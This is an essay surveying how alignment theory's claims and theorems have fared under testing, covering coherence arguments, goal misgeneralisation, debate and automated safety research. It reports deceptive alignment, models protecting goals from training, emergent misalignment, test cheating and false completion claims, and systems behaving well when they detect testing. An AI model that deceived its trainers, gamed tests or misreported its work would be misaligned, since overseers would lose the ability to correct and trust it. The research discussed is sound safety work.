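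The best-known theorem in this area is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences between gambles can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. One of these, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

In his 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy. The theorems people cite either don't concern dominated strategies or assume that the agent's preferences are complete. An agent with incomplete preferences violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but their theorem doesn't show that the agent will lose anything.

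Incomplete preferences are different from indifference. Suppose someone can't choose between a week in Rome and a week of hiking. If they were exactly indifferent, adding $50 to the Rome trip would make them prefer Rome. But many people would still have no preference between the two trips, even though they would rather have Rome with $50 than Rome without it.

Thornley argues that an agent like this can avoid being exploited if it never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Suppose it starts with Rome and $50. It has no preference between that and hiking, so it may agree to swap. It also has no preference between hiking and Rome without the $50, so without the rule it may swap again and end up $50 worse off. With the rule, it refuses the second swap because it has already turned down Rome with $50, which it prefers to Rome alone. It goes hiking, and its preferences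 are still incomplete.

### Replies to Thornley

There are money-pump arguments for completeness, including one in a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. But his argument assumes that a rational agent considers only what it can still get, and Thornley's rule breaks this assumption because the agent has to remember what it turned down. Some philosophers think it is irrational to let lost options influence a choice. Even if they are right, an engineer could easily build an AI that keeps a list of the options it has turned down.

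Wentworth and Lorell replied later in 2023 that a capable agent would want to fill in its missing preferences. They compared an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee where every member has a veto. Suppose Ann and Bob are the only members, and they expect one of two equally likely offers. Under the first, Ann would gain 10 and Bob would lose 1. Under the second, Bob would gain 10 and Ann would lose 1. With vetoes, the committee would turn down either offer. If the members agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, each can expect to gain ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.5. Both therefore have a reason to give up their vetoes, which would make the committee act more like a single maximiser.

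This reply has some force, but the committee gains only if its members can foresee such offers and the offers have this pattern of large gains and small losses. An agent whose preferences never produce the pattern has no reason to change. Sami Petersen also proved in 2023 that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid choosing dominated strategies by following a general rule, which supports Thornley's narrower claim.

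Rohin Shah had already raised a different difficulty in 2018. Any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can depend on the agent's whole history. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that assigns 1 to a lifetime of twitching and 0 to everything else. Similarly, the agent with the apple may value the swaps themselves. So even if a coherence theorem is correct, we can't use it to predict how an AI will behave without a further assumption about what the AI cares about.

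Thornley seems to be right that the theorem people were citing doesn't exist. His critics may still be right about advanced AI, because training could remove gaps in a system's preferences even if logic doesn't require it. That claim would need evidence about the effects of training. The gaps also have a practical use. In 2024 Thornley proposed training AI systems to have no preference between being switched off earlier and later, so that they wouldn't use resources to influence when that happens.

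### How soon people noticed

Gillen and Harwood found the error in the natural latents proof in about eight weeks. They were outside the project but wanted to use the result, and they could check its predictions numerically. The project's researchers agreed almost at once. Voevodsky took fifteen years to accept Simpson's counterexample, but Simpson couldn't say which step of the proof was wrong, as Gillen and Harwood could.

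Readers questioned the definitions in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" soon after it appeared, and the paper had already listed several of the problems. But Turner did not reject the assumption that reward is the agent's goal until 2022, and the theorem can still mislead people who know only the paper's title.

The gap in the coherence argument lasted longest. Omohundro was already using an argument of this kind in 2008, and Thornley's essay made the gap widely known only fifteen years later. Decision theorists had long known that completeness was a questionable axiom, but it took someone trained in decision theory to look up what the theorems said. People still disagree about how much the gap matters.

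These are three well-known cases, not a random sample, and they leave out any errors that are still undiscovered. Still, the difference in speed is to be expected, because anyone with a laptop can check a counterexample to a bound, but no calculation can show whether a reward function is a goal or whether a future AI will have complete preferences.

### Recent work on definitions and conditions

On 11 August 2026, after about a month of work with AI models, Lorell published a proof of the larger natural latents theorem, written in Lean. The theorem again measures errors with the KL divergence and adds them up. For any two variables with finitely many values, there is a latent that anyone can calculate from the observations without guessing and whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of any other latent. Lorell declined to write the argument in prose because it was too ugly to share.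 Other people then used AI to reduce the constant from 1,771 to below 7, and one of them gave a computer proof that it must be more than 2.

One reader worried that the AI might have proved something slightly different from what Lorell intended. Another had formalised the same conjecture by hand before the proof appeared, and connected the proof to that version with a little extra code. This check protects well against a mistranslated theorem, but it can't show that natural latents are the right way to describe concepts, or that an AI and a person will agree closely enough in their predictions for the translation result to apply. One contributor, who had used a great deal of computing on the problem, didn't think it was especially important to the wider programme.

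Vanessa Kosoy is trying to weaken a bridging assumption common in standard theorems about learning, that one of the agent's hypotheses describes its environment exactly. This can't be true of an AI in the real world, which is far more complicated than anything the AI could represent. In Kosoy's approach, called infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a partial description of the environment. For example, it might specify only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%, and the agent then prepares for the worst case. If carrying an umbrella is a loss of 1 and getting soaked is a loss of 4, going without one could mean an average loss as high as 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so the agent takes the umbrella.

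In 2025 Alexander Appel and Kosoy proved limits on how much an agent of this kind loses while it is learning. Their theorems still assume that one of the hypotheses is right about whatever it describes, but that is much more plausible than one being right about everything.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, want to explain a neural network's behaviour well enough to notice when the network behaves normally for an abnormal reason. They don't have an agreed definition of an explanation and are working on one. In 2025 they proposed a precise conjecture to test whether the kind of explanation they want could exist.

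ARC's conjecture concerns random reversible circuits, which scramble a string of zeros and ones in a way that could be undone. About a million (2²⁰) of the possible 30-digit strings end in ten zeros. A random circuit should turn roughly one in 1,024 of these, or about 1,024 in total, into a string that also ends in ten zeros. A circuit that did this for none of them would be very unlikely unless something in its structure explained it. ARC conjectures that for every such circuit there is a reasonably short piece of evidence that a fast program can check, and that the program will wrongly accept at most 1% of random circuits.

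Somebody can prove a conjecture like this false, so ARC can find out if it's wrong, which it couldn't do with a vague idea of explanation. In 2025 ARC also set itself the more practical target of estimating a network's average output by analysing its weights, as accurately as one could by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computing. Anyone can measure whether a method meets this target. Neither test would show that the explanations are good enough to catch a deceptive AI.

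### Testing the conditions on real systems

To find out whether these theorems apply to real AI, researchers would have to check whether trained systems meet each of the theorems' conditions, which better proofs can't show.

To test the power-seeking theorem, researchers could train thousands of agents in one small environment, each with a different shuffled reward, and count how many avoid being switched off. In the example with three rooms, perfect agents would avoid it in 75% of cases. If trained agents came close to the rate for perfect agents in many environments, Turner's doubts about reward would matter less for the theorem. A rate of 40% in the three-room example would suggest that training doesn't produce the maximisers the theorem describes. The comparison would be most useful if the researchers wrote down their predictions first.

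To test the coherence argument, researchers could look for pairs of outcomes between which a model has no settled preference, then improve one slightly, such as by adding $50 to the trip to Rome. If the model then usually chooses the improved outcome, and more capable models do so more often, preferences are becoming more complete, as Thornley's critics expect. If the gaps remain in models that are otherwise very good at achieving their goals, the critics are probably wrong about those models. To test natural latents, researchers could train two networks separately and check whether the latents found in one can be calculated from the other.

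A theorem would be a poor guide to the next AI system if tests showed that no current system meets its conditions. Finding that current systems do meet them would be weaker evidence, because a more capable system might not. But it would give theorists a reason besides mathematical elegance to expect their assumptions to hold.

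## How untested claims about AI fared once they could be tested

Much of the early writing on alignment consists of claims in ordinary language about how AI will behave, not theorems. Researchers can now test some of these claims. If alignment theory is a young experimental science, a fair number of those tested should have proved correct.

### A goal that training did not intend

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argued that training can produce the wrong goal because it keeps whatever scores well on the training examples, and several goals may score equally well. Suppose we reward an agent for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. "Go to doors" and "go to red things" then earn the same reward. If we later put the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it might skilfully find its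 way to the red objects instead of the doors.

They gave reasons to expect the wrong goal fairly often. A substitute can be simpler than the real goal, or need less computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of having children twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can simply avoid stubbing its toe. (They offered evolution only as an analogy, and didn't expect it to survive close scrutiny.)

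Two years later, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) tested this in video games. In CoinRun, an agent runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

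The experimenters tested whether the agent was heading for the wall next to the coin's usual place by using a wall it could pass through. The agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest value to standing just in front of the wall. Two parts of one agent had learned different wrong goals, which makes it harder to describe a trained system as having a single goal.

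In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. The agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it took detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

Theorists had suggested some of these tests before anyone ran them, so nobody invented the theory afterwards to explain the results. Matthew Barnett proposed the keys and chests experiment in 2019, and Hubinger proposed a version of one maze experiment in 2020. But the theory left many questions open. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape, which nothing in the 2019 argument implied.

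In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) accept that the idea shows only that a system could learn either goal, not which one it will learn. They also collected cases from other kinds of AI. In one, they gave a language model ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown quantities, in which it had to ask the user for the missing values. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it tended to ask, "What's 6?"

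Another of Shah and colleagues' examples involved an agent that nobody had built to show the problem. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the experimenters replaced the expert with a bot that took the worst possible order, the agent followed the bot and did far worse than if it had moved at random, even though its inputs showed that it was losing points. But Shah and colleagues had designed many of their other examples to produce the problem, and they say that these give little evidence of how likely it is in practice.

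### How much of the 2019 argument this supports

Tests have largely supported the general claim that a system can be competent, receive the right reward throughout its training and still pursue something else. Alignment theorists deserve only part of the credit, because other researchers already knew that neural networks often rely on misleading cues. The theorists added the warning that a system might then pursue the wrong goal skilfully, which can do more harm than breaking down.

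Hubinger and colleagues' more distinctive claim was that training might produce "mesa-optimizers", networks that search through possible plans for the ones that best serve an objective they represent internally. By their definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Watching an agent run past a coin therefore can't confirm the claim, and Langosco and colleagues say their work does not address it.

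The 2019 paper also described a worse possibility, deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that training won't change its goal. Suppose a robot wants to reach corner B, but its trainers want it to reach corner A. It will make five runs, and the trainers can correct it after either of the first two but not later. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs and B on the rest, it reaches B three times. To deceive its trainers this way, the robot must care about later runs, understand what its trainers want, and expect the corrections to stop.

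Researchers have since seen models act strategically to influence their own training, in ways that Carlsmith says closely resemble the "scheming" he had analysed theoretically a year before. In the newest evidence, from October 2026, Højmark and Newman (2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*) report that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, that its current actions could shape later models. For example, it considers that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely.

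This is fairly good evidence that a model can understand its position well enough for deceptive alignment. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the prediction, because GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Also, unlike the agent in the coin game, language models learn from internet text, which includes years of discussion about AIs that deceive their trainers. A model that reasons in this way may partly be repeating the prediction.

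### Debate, corrected by trial

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI debaters to win over a human judge in an exchange of short statements.

In a debate, one AI might defend a false answer with an argument of a million steps, one of which is wrong. Its opponent says which half contains the mistake, then which quarter, and so on. After about 20 rounds, a single step is left, and a person can check it. In complexity theory terms, if both debaters played perfectly, a judge with limited time could settle any question in PSPACE, which is roughly the set of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time. Without a debate, the same judge could handle only problems whose solutions are quick to check.

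In the first debate experiment, the judge was a simple program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. When two AI agents competed to convince it, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that whether debate would work in practice depended partly on facts about people. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), that it believed this or a similar method could eventually help train AI for tasks far beyond human abilities.

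A team at OpenAI tested debate in 2019 with people as both debaters and judges. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Both debaters understood the puzzle but only one was honest, and the judge had to work out which answer was right. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

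Free discussion didn't work reliably, even with clever judges who spent about an hour on it. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the conversation away from their weak points. The team therefore made each round concentrate on a single disputed claim. Dishonest debaters then took advantage of ambiguity and reinterpreted their earlier statements to suit the current round. In response, the team let a debater question a "copy" of the opponent that did not know what had happened since the statement. (With people, a teammate could play the copy.)

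The team also had to correct the scoring. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a dishonest debater who calls it 99.99% certain will look better than an honest one 98% of the time. The team switched to a rule that heavily penalises overconfidence in the remaining 2% of cases.

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had found a problem they couldn't fix, which they described in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater can build a long argument with a few bad steps that neither debater can locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't say which half of the argument contains a mistake, so the method of finding the mistake by repeatedly halving the argument fails.

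Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known not to be prime but never publicly factored. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without learning something about the factors that nobody knows. Checking steps at random doesn't help much either, because if one step in a thousand is wrong and the judge can check 20, the chance of finding it is 2%.

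Honest arguments can also be long and fragile, and a dishonest opponent can always say they probably contain a mistake. The judge then sees nearly the same thing whether the argument is honest or misleading. Barnes and Christiano could construct such misleading arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They called their earlier hope for debate "overly optimistic".

Irving and others had partly anticipated the problem years earlier, when they pointed out that the best move in a debate might be too hard to compute. The trials then showed that people could create such situations often, and in plain English. This seems to be the best example so far of alignment theory working like a science. The proposal was precise enough to be shown wrong, its supporters tried to break it, and finding the flaw took less than three years and required no advanced AI.

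### The mathematical repairs

The original theory assumed that an honest debater could do an enormous amount of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives new rules under which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. For a problem of size 50, the honest side might need 50² (2,500) steps while the dishonest side uses 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion).

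This did not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments for debates that repeatedly break a question into smaller ones. In 2025 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, described a set of debate rules that addresses it. A theorem shows that under these rules an honest debater can win with about as much computing as the opponent uses, provided that the argument is stable, which roughly means that tiny changes in the probabilities of individual steps don't change the conclusion. The long, fragile arguments in the physics debates may well fail this condition. The theorem therefore replaces a known flaw with a bridging assumption that real arguments are stable, which will also have to be tested.

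The theorem is also only one part of what developers would need. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, sets out how they might use debate to argue that an AI research assistant won't sabotage its company's work. They would have to show that:

1. the AI has become good at the debate game;
2. being good at it means that the AI is mostly honest;
3. the AI won't become much less honest once it is in use;
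4. the work it does can tolerate a few errors.

Theorems bear mainly on the second claim, and the others depend on how training and deployment go.

Recent experiments on judges have had mixed results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had AIs debate questions about stories, and human judges who couldn't read the stories chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. That is a success, but the debaters could settle many disputes by quoting the story, which no one can do for a hard question in physics. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) is less encouraging. In its experiments, AI debaters keep the same facts and conclusions but change how they present them, so any difference in the verdict comes from style.

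### A result that theory missed

A field's record also includes things it should have predicted but didn't. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with a security flaw and doesn't mention it to the user. The examples contained nothing else objectionable. But when the researchers asked the model about unrelated matters, it sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi leaders or gave a bored user dangerous advice. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with almost none of the original GPT-4o's.

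They called this emergent misalignment. Learning to write bad code was not enough to cause it, since the same code had no such effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something more general about what sort of assistant would deceive its users.

Before publishing, the researchers gave other experts a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The experts rated the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the praise of Nazis.

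This survey is better evidence than most in this area because the experts answered before they knew the result. It shows that years of thought about how training might produce the wrong goals had not led people to expect one of the most striking ways it does. Theorists had mostly imagined systems that learn a close proxy for the intended goal. A model that is trained on sloppy code and then expresses contempt for humanity doesn't fit that picture well. But no theory had ruled this result out, so the survey doesn't show that a theory made a false prediction.

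Researchers are still working out when emergent misalignment appears. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it is broad but uneven, with some questions producing much worse answers than others. They could partly predict which questions from the model's internal activity before the harmful training began. They also varied the learning schedule, looking for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but became less misaligned in general, and found no strong example. So the effect has some regularity that a theory could capture, although researchers discovered it by experiment.

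### Whether early writers expected AI to misunderstand us

In 2023 Barnett, who had suggested the experiment with keys and chests, argued in a LessWrong essay that one of the field's early predictions had failed. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others had stressed how complex human values are, and how badly things could go if a powerful machine pursued a crude version of them. In a 2007 story, Yudkowsky imagined wishing for a device to get your mother out of a burning building. The device grants the wish by blowing up the building, which throws her out of it. GPT-4 would immediately identify the problem with that plan.

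Barnett argued that these writers had expected developers to find it very hard to get a usable system that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. He did not claim that they had expected a superintelligence to fail to understand people. Developers can now ask a language model whether a plan is acceptable, and it usually gives a sensible answer. He concluded that this part of the problem had turned out easier than the writers had suggested, and that they should say so.

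Yudkowsky and Bensinger replied that Barnett had misread them. They said their worry had always been how to make an AI care about human values, since an AI can know what people want without wanting it too. They have good textual evidence for this. Bensinger's essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* was published in 2013, and Bostrom wrote in 2014 that an AI which carried out its instructions horribly might understand perfectly well that its programmers had meant something else. On this account, the complexity of human values mattered because it leaves so many ways for a system to end up with the wrong goal.

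The defenders are right that GPT-4's understanding of human intentions does not refute the claim that an AI might not care about them. But Barnett has a point about the order of events. Bostrom had also argued that developers could not wait until an AI understood their intentions before giving it the right goals, because by then it would resist any attempt to change its goals. Language models have understood human intentions fairly well for several years, and developers still retrain them routinely. This gives developers a chance to shape an AI's goals after it understands their intentions, which Bostrom's argument seemed to rule out.

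The argument may still be partly right. Some models have acted to protect their goals from training, which is the kind of resistance Bostrom had in mind, though so far it has not stopped developers from changing them. Barnett and his critics agree about what GPT-4 can do but disagree about what people meant ten or fifteen years earlier. Their dispute shows how hard it is to score a prediction when the people who made it never wrote down what would count against it.

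### What a fair count would need

These cases are famous, which is a reason to be suspicious of them, because people who write about a field's successes choose them after they know the results. Suppose researchers have tested 40 early claims and half held up. If people remember 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures, they will remember 16 successes and 4 failures, and think the field was right four times out of five.

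Vague claims make this worse, because almost any result can seem to fit them. For example, theorists had often warned that training can have unexpected effects, and someone could say that they therefore foresaw emergent misalignment. *The Waluigi Effect*, a 2023 LessWrong post, came closer, arguing that training a chatbot to have a good trait can make it easier to bring out the opposite one. But nobody seems to have used it to predict what would happen to a model trained on insecure code.

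A fair count would start, like the test Chalmers suggests for philosophy, with a list from a particular date, chosen by people who were not looking for successes. One candidate is the list of five practical problems in the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which includes reward hacking and the danger that a system will cause damage while it tries things out. Today's language models often hack their rewards. Damage from trying things out was mainly a worry about robots and has probably mattered less for chatbots. Even this short list would therefore give a mixed result. The count should also cover more speculative writing, such as Bostrom's book, where failures may be more common.

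Someone would then have to turn each claim into a statement that could be false, and write down what would count against it before looking at the evidence. Judges who don't know who made each claim could score it. They would need a category for claims that nobody has tested, since leaving these out would favour the claims that were easiest to test. They would also have to avoid counting one idea several times. For example, the coin, maze and key experiments all test much the same claim.

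The count would also need to be compared with what other people expected. If theorists had given a result an 80% chance and other machine-learning researchers had given it 75%, its success would hardly favour the theorists. If the other researchers had given it 10%, its success would be eight times as likely on the theorists' view as on the other researchers' view. For most early claims, nobody recorded such probabilities, and it is too late to get honest ones now. Researchers could still record them for untested claims, much as Betley and colleagues asked experts about their results before publishing them.

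## Whether errors would be found in time

It can take years to learn whether a recorded prediction was right. In most fields such a delay does little harm, as with Voevodsky's false theorem, but alignment researchers may need to find an error before a developer decides whether to release its next model. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that a developer could base that decision on a safety assessment that is convincing but wrong.

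Under one plan, AI does more and more of the alignment research. One generation of AI agents works with human researchers to study the next generation and estimate how likely it is to be scheming, which here means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If the risk looks low enough, the developer releases the new agents, which then help assess their successors.

Bowkis and colleagues set aside the danger that scheming agents could sabotage this research. They argue that the plan could fail even if none of the agents has hidden goals, because people could trust an assessment that contains unnoticed mistakes.

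Any such mistake would affect later generations too. Suppose each assessment has a 95% chance of being right if all the earlier ones were right. The chance that the first ten are all right is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

### Work that people grade badly

Some research tasks have clear standards of success, so experts can agree on whether a proof is correct or a program runs. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks without such standards "fuzzy". Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to check, since people can tell whether a picture shows a bus even if they can't define a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge, which Bowkis and colleagues call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks".

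Tasks of this kind include deciding what a test of today's model shows about a more capable one, combining dozens of uncertain results into a single estimate of risk, and choosing which research to pursue. Tasks that look straightforward often require similar judgements. For example, an agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to create, and how to interpret and report what the model does.

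Other fields have fuzzy tasks too, but people there can often wait and see what happens. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) gives the example of training an AI to make money. A developer could reward it for increasing the value of a virtual trading account, then a real account, then a whole company. Each stage gives more direct feedback and carries more financial and legal risk, but a company can survive a few mistakes. For alignment, the direct test would be to release a misaligned superintelligence. The safe tests include asking whether the research looks good to human evaluators, which may have little to do with whether it is good. Griffin worries that there may be no useful tests between these two extremes.

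One reader replied that AI has improved quickly but continuously, and that the gaps between models are shrinking because companies release them more often. If that continues, each model will be a fairly good guide to the next, and developers can learn from failures that do limited damage. This is probably the best reason to think that alignment has some safe feedback. But frequent releases also leave less time to find mistakes. If a company releases a model every four months, an error that takes two years to find can affect six models.

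### Why AI-written research may hide its mistakes better

Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI-written research to be harder for reviewers to spot than human researchers' mistakes. One reason is that developers train AI on human approval, which discourages only the mistakes people notice.

Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 100 of a kind that they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers find 100 mistakes and miss 100. If training then removes each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 10 of the first kind and 90 of the second remain. Reviewers now find only 18 mistakes but still miss 82, so the research appears to have improved much more than it has.

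AI can also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that designs a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name the model being tested can see. Agents can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and some of their arguments may eventually be too hard for any human to follow.

AI already sometimes presents bad work as good. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People could catch these models by looking at the code, so the results don't show that reviewers will be unable to tell when work is bad. AI can also help with reviewing, so the outcome depends on whether it gets better at finding subtle mistakes as quickly as it gets better at making them.

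### Ten studies that share an assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each give some evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of why AI models behave as they do. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be misleading.

Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before anyone studies it. Researchers then complete ten studies, and each gives a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe. If the studies are independent, we can multiply these ratios. The odds that the system is safe are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance that it is unsafe is about 0.1%.

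Now suppose that all ten studies assume the system can't tell when people are testing it, and that this assumption is 80% likely to hold. If it fails, the system behaves well in every study whether or not it is safe. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that a safe system always passes, while an unsafe one passes each study half the time when the assumption holds. Then

P(ten passes | safe) = 1,

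P(ten passes | unsafe) = 0.8 × (½)¹⁰ + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.201.

The odds that the system is safe are now only about 5 to 1, and the chance that it is unsafe is about 17%.

The ten passes also raise the probability that the assumption is false from 20% to about 33%. If it is false, the studies give no evidence about safety, and the system is still 50% likely to be unsafe, as it was at the start. Half of 33% is about 17%, which is nearly all the remaining risk.

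More studies of the same kind would barely help, because even a thousand could not raise the odds above 5 to 1. One new study that favoured "safe" by 2 to 1 without relying on the assumption would raise the odds to about 10 to 1. Researchers could also test the assumption itself. If they had been 98% sure of it from the start, the original ten studies would have given odds of about 48 to 1.

A perfect record can even be a bad sign. Suppose that, when the assumption holds, a safe system passes each study 80% of the time and an unsafe one 40% of the time. Each pass then favours "safe" by 2 to 1, but even a safe system would pass all ten studies only 11% of the time. Ten passes therefore suggest that something is wrong with the studies. The odds that the system is safe fall to about 1.4 to 1, which leaves about a 41% chance that it is unsafe.

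Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied similar reasoning to reports about catastrophes, such as the fear that a particle collider might threaten humanity. A report gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. To get the overall probability, we also have to consider the possibility that the argument is flawed:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed).

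Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure. The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. They recommend looking for a second, independent argument, which ten studies with a shared assumption don't provide.

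Shared assumptions can be hard to find. A shared technique is easy to spot, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be connected even when no two of them are. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do this becomes unreliable at the same time. AI debate in its present form doesn't solve the problem, because it breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, while a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another.

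The 17% is not necessarily typical, because nobody can measure precisely how likely a shared assumption is to hold. But treating the studies as independent amounts to being certain that the assumption holds, which is harder to defend than a rough guess at its probability.

### Using experiments to improve judgement

Carlsmith considered many of these difficulties in 2025 and was more hopeful. He thinks people can evaluate empirical alignment research fairly well, so developers should automate it first. They could then use enormous amounts of automated empirical work to find better ways of evaluating conceptual research.

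Automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on how AI can help people judge arguments. They could also study whether good work on problems people can grade carries over to problems they can't. Carlsmith imagines training an AI on physics problems of difficulty 1 and testing it on problems of difficulty 2. If it does well, people have some reason to trust it on problems of difficulty 3, which they can't grade. Researchers could also examine a model's internal activity for signs that it is trying to mislead them.

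Two other considerations make Carlsmith's proposal more plausible. The AI would only need to match the best human researchers, so people would not have to judge the work of a superintelligence. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to solve the same problem in fields such as biology, where they want AI to do reliable work but its quality can be hard to judge. But Carlsmith accepts that the solutions may arrive too late, and that mistakes in alignment could do more harm than mistakes in those fields.

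A reader of his essay found a weakness in the physics example. An AI might learn to produce answers that look good to people instead of answers that are good. People can tell the difference on problems of difficulty 1 and 2, so both goals lead to the same answers there. On problems of difficulty 3, the two goals could lead to different answers, and nobody would notice. Bowkis and colleagues similarly object that researchers can't directly measure whether an ability has carried over to a task they can't grade.

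Experiments of this kind are therefore better at ruling out methods than at proving that they work. If a way of supervising AI fails on questions with known answers, nobody should rely on it when the answers are unknown. Ruling out methods would still be useful, because many proposed ones may fail the test.

### What a correct analysis can leave out

Another reader asked how anyone could tell whether an AI doing research was missing important ideas. A person can usually check an omission that the AI points out in a paper, but may have nothing to check if the AI reports that nothing is missing.

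The reader had recently looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals after nerve cells release them. One source gave about 1 millisecond and another about 10. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers. The reader attributed the difference to a false assumption in one experiment about what was being measured. The chemical can clear from the gap between the cells before they have reabsorbed it. Somebody had to think of this before anyone could test it.

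Carlsmith replied that biologists could test the explanation once somebody had suggested it, which makes it normal science by his definition. He added that AI would also need to come up with good ideas to discover better ways of building AI, so this need doesn't make alignment research especially hard to automate. The reader roughly agreed with the comparison, but thought AI might need quite different training methods to become good at either.

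The comparison shows whether alignment will fall behind other research, but not whether a safety assessment is complete. A new way of building AI can be useful even if its inventor overlooked a better one, but a safety assessment may be worthless if it omits one way the system could be dangerous. In the example of the ten studies, every result could be correct, and the assessment could still omit the fact that they all depend on the same assumption.

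A third participant suggested the more modest standard that AI should not be much worse than human researchers at raising important considerations. Researchers could test this by giving an AI old papers in which people later found omissions, as long as the AI had not already read about those omissions.

### A published physics paper with an idea from GPT-5

Physicists recently argued about a paper that critics think left out the key idea. Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, announced in late 2025 that he had probably published the first theoretical physics paper whose main idea came from an AI. Hsu explains in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that GPT-5 proposed the idea, and that he had some AI models generate steps of the research while others checked them. The paper then passed peer review at *Physics Letters B*.

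In ordinary quantum mechanics, the law that determines how a system changes does not depend on the system's current state. Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, asked whether a nonlinear theory, in which the law does depend on the state, could be compatible with relativity. Relativity allows observers to divide spacetime into successive moments in different ways, and a theory's predictions must not depend on which one they use. GPT-5 suggested testing this by checking whether moving time forward slightly at one place and then at a distant one gives the same result as doing so in the opposite order. Hsu concluded that nonlinear theories generally fail this test.

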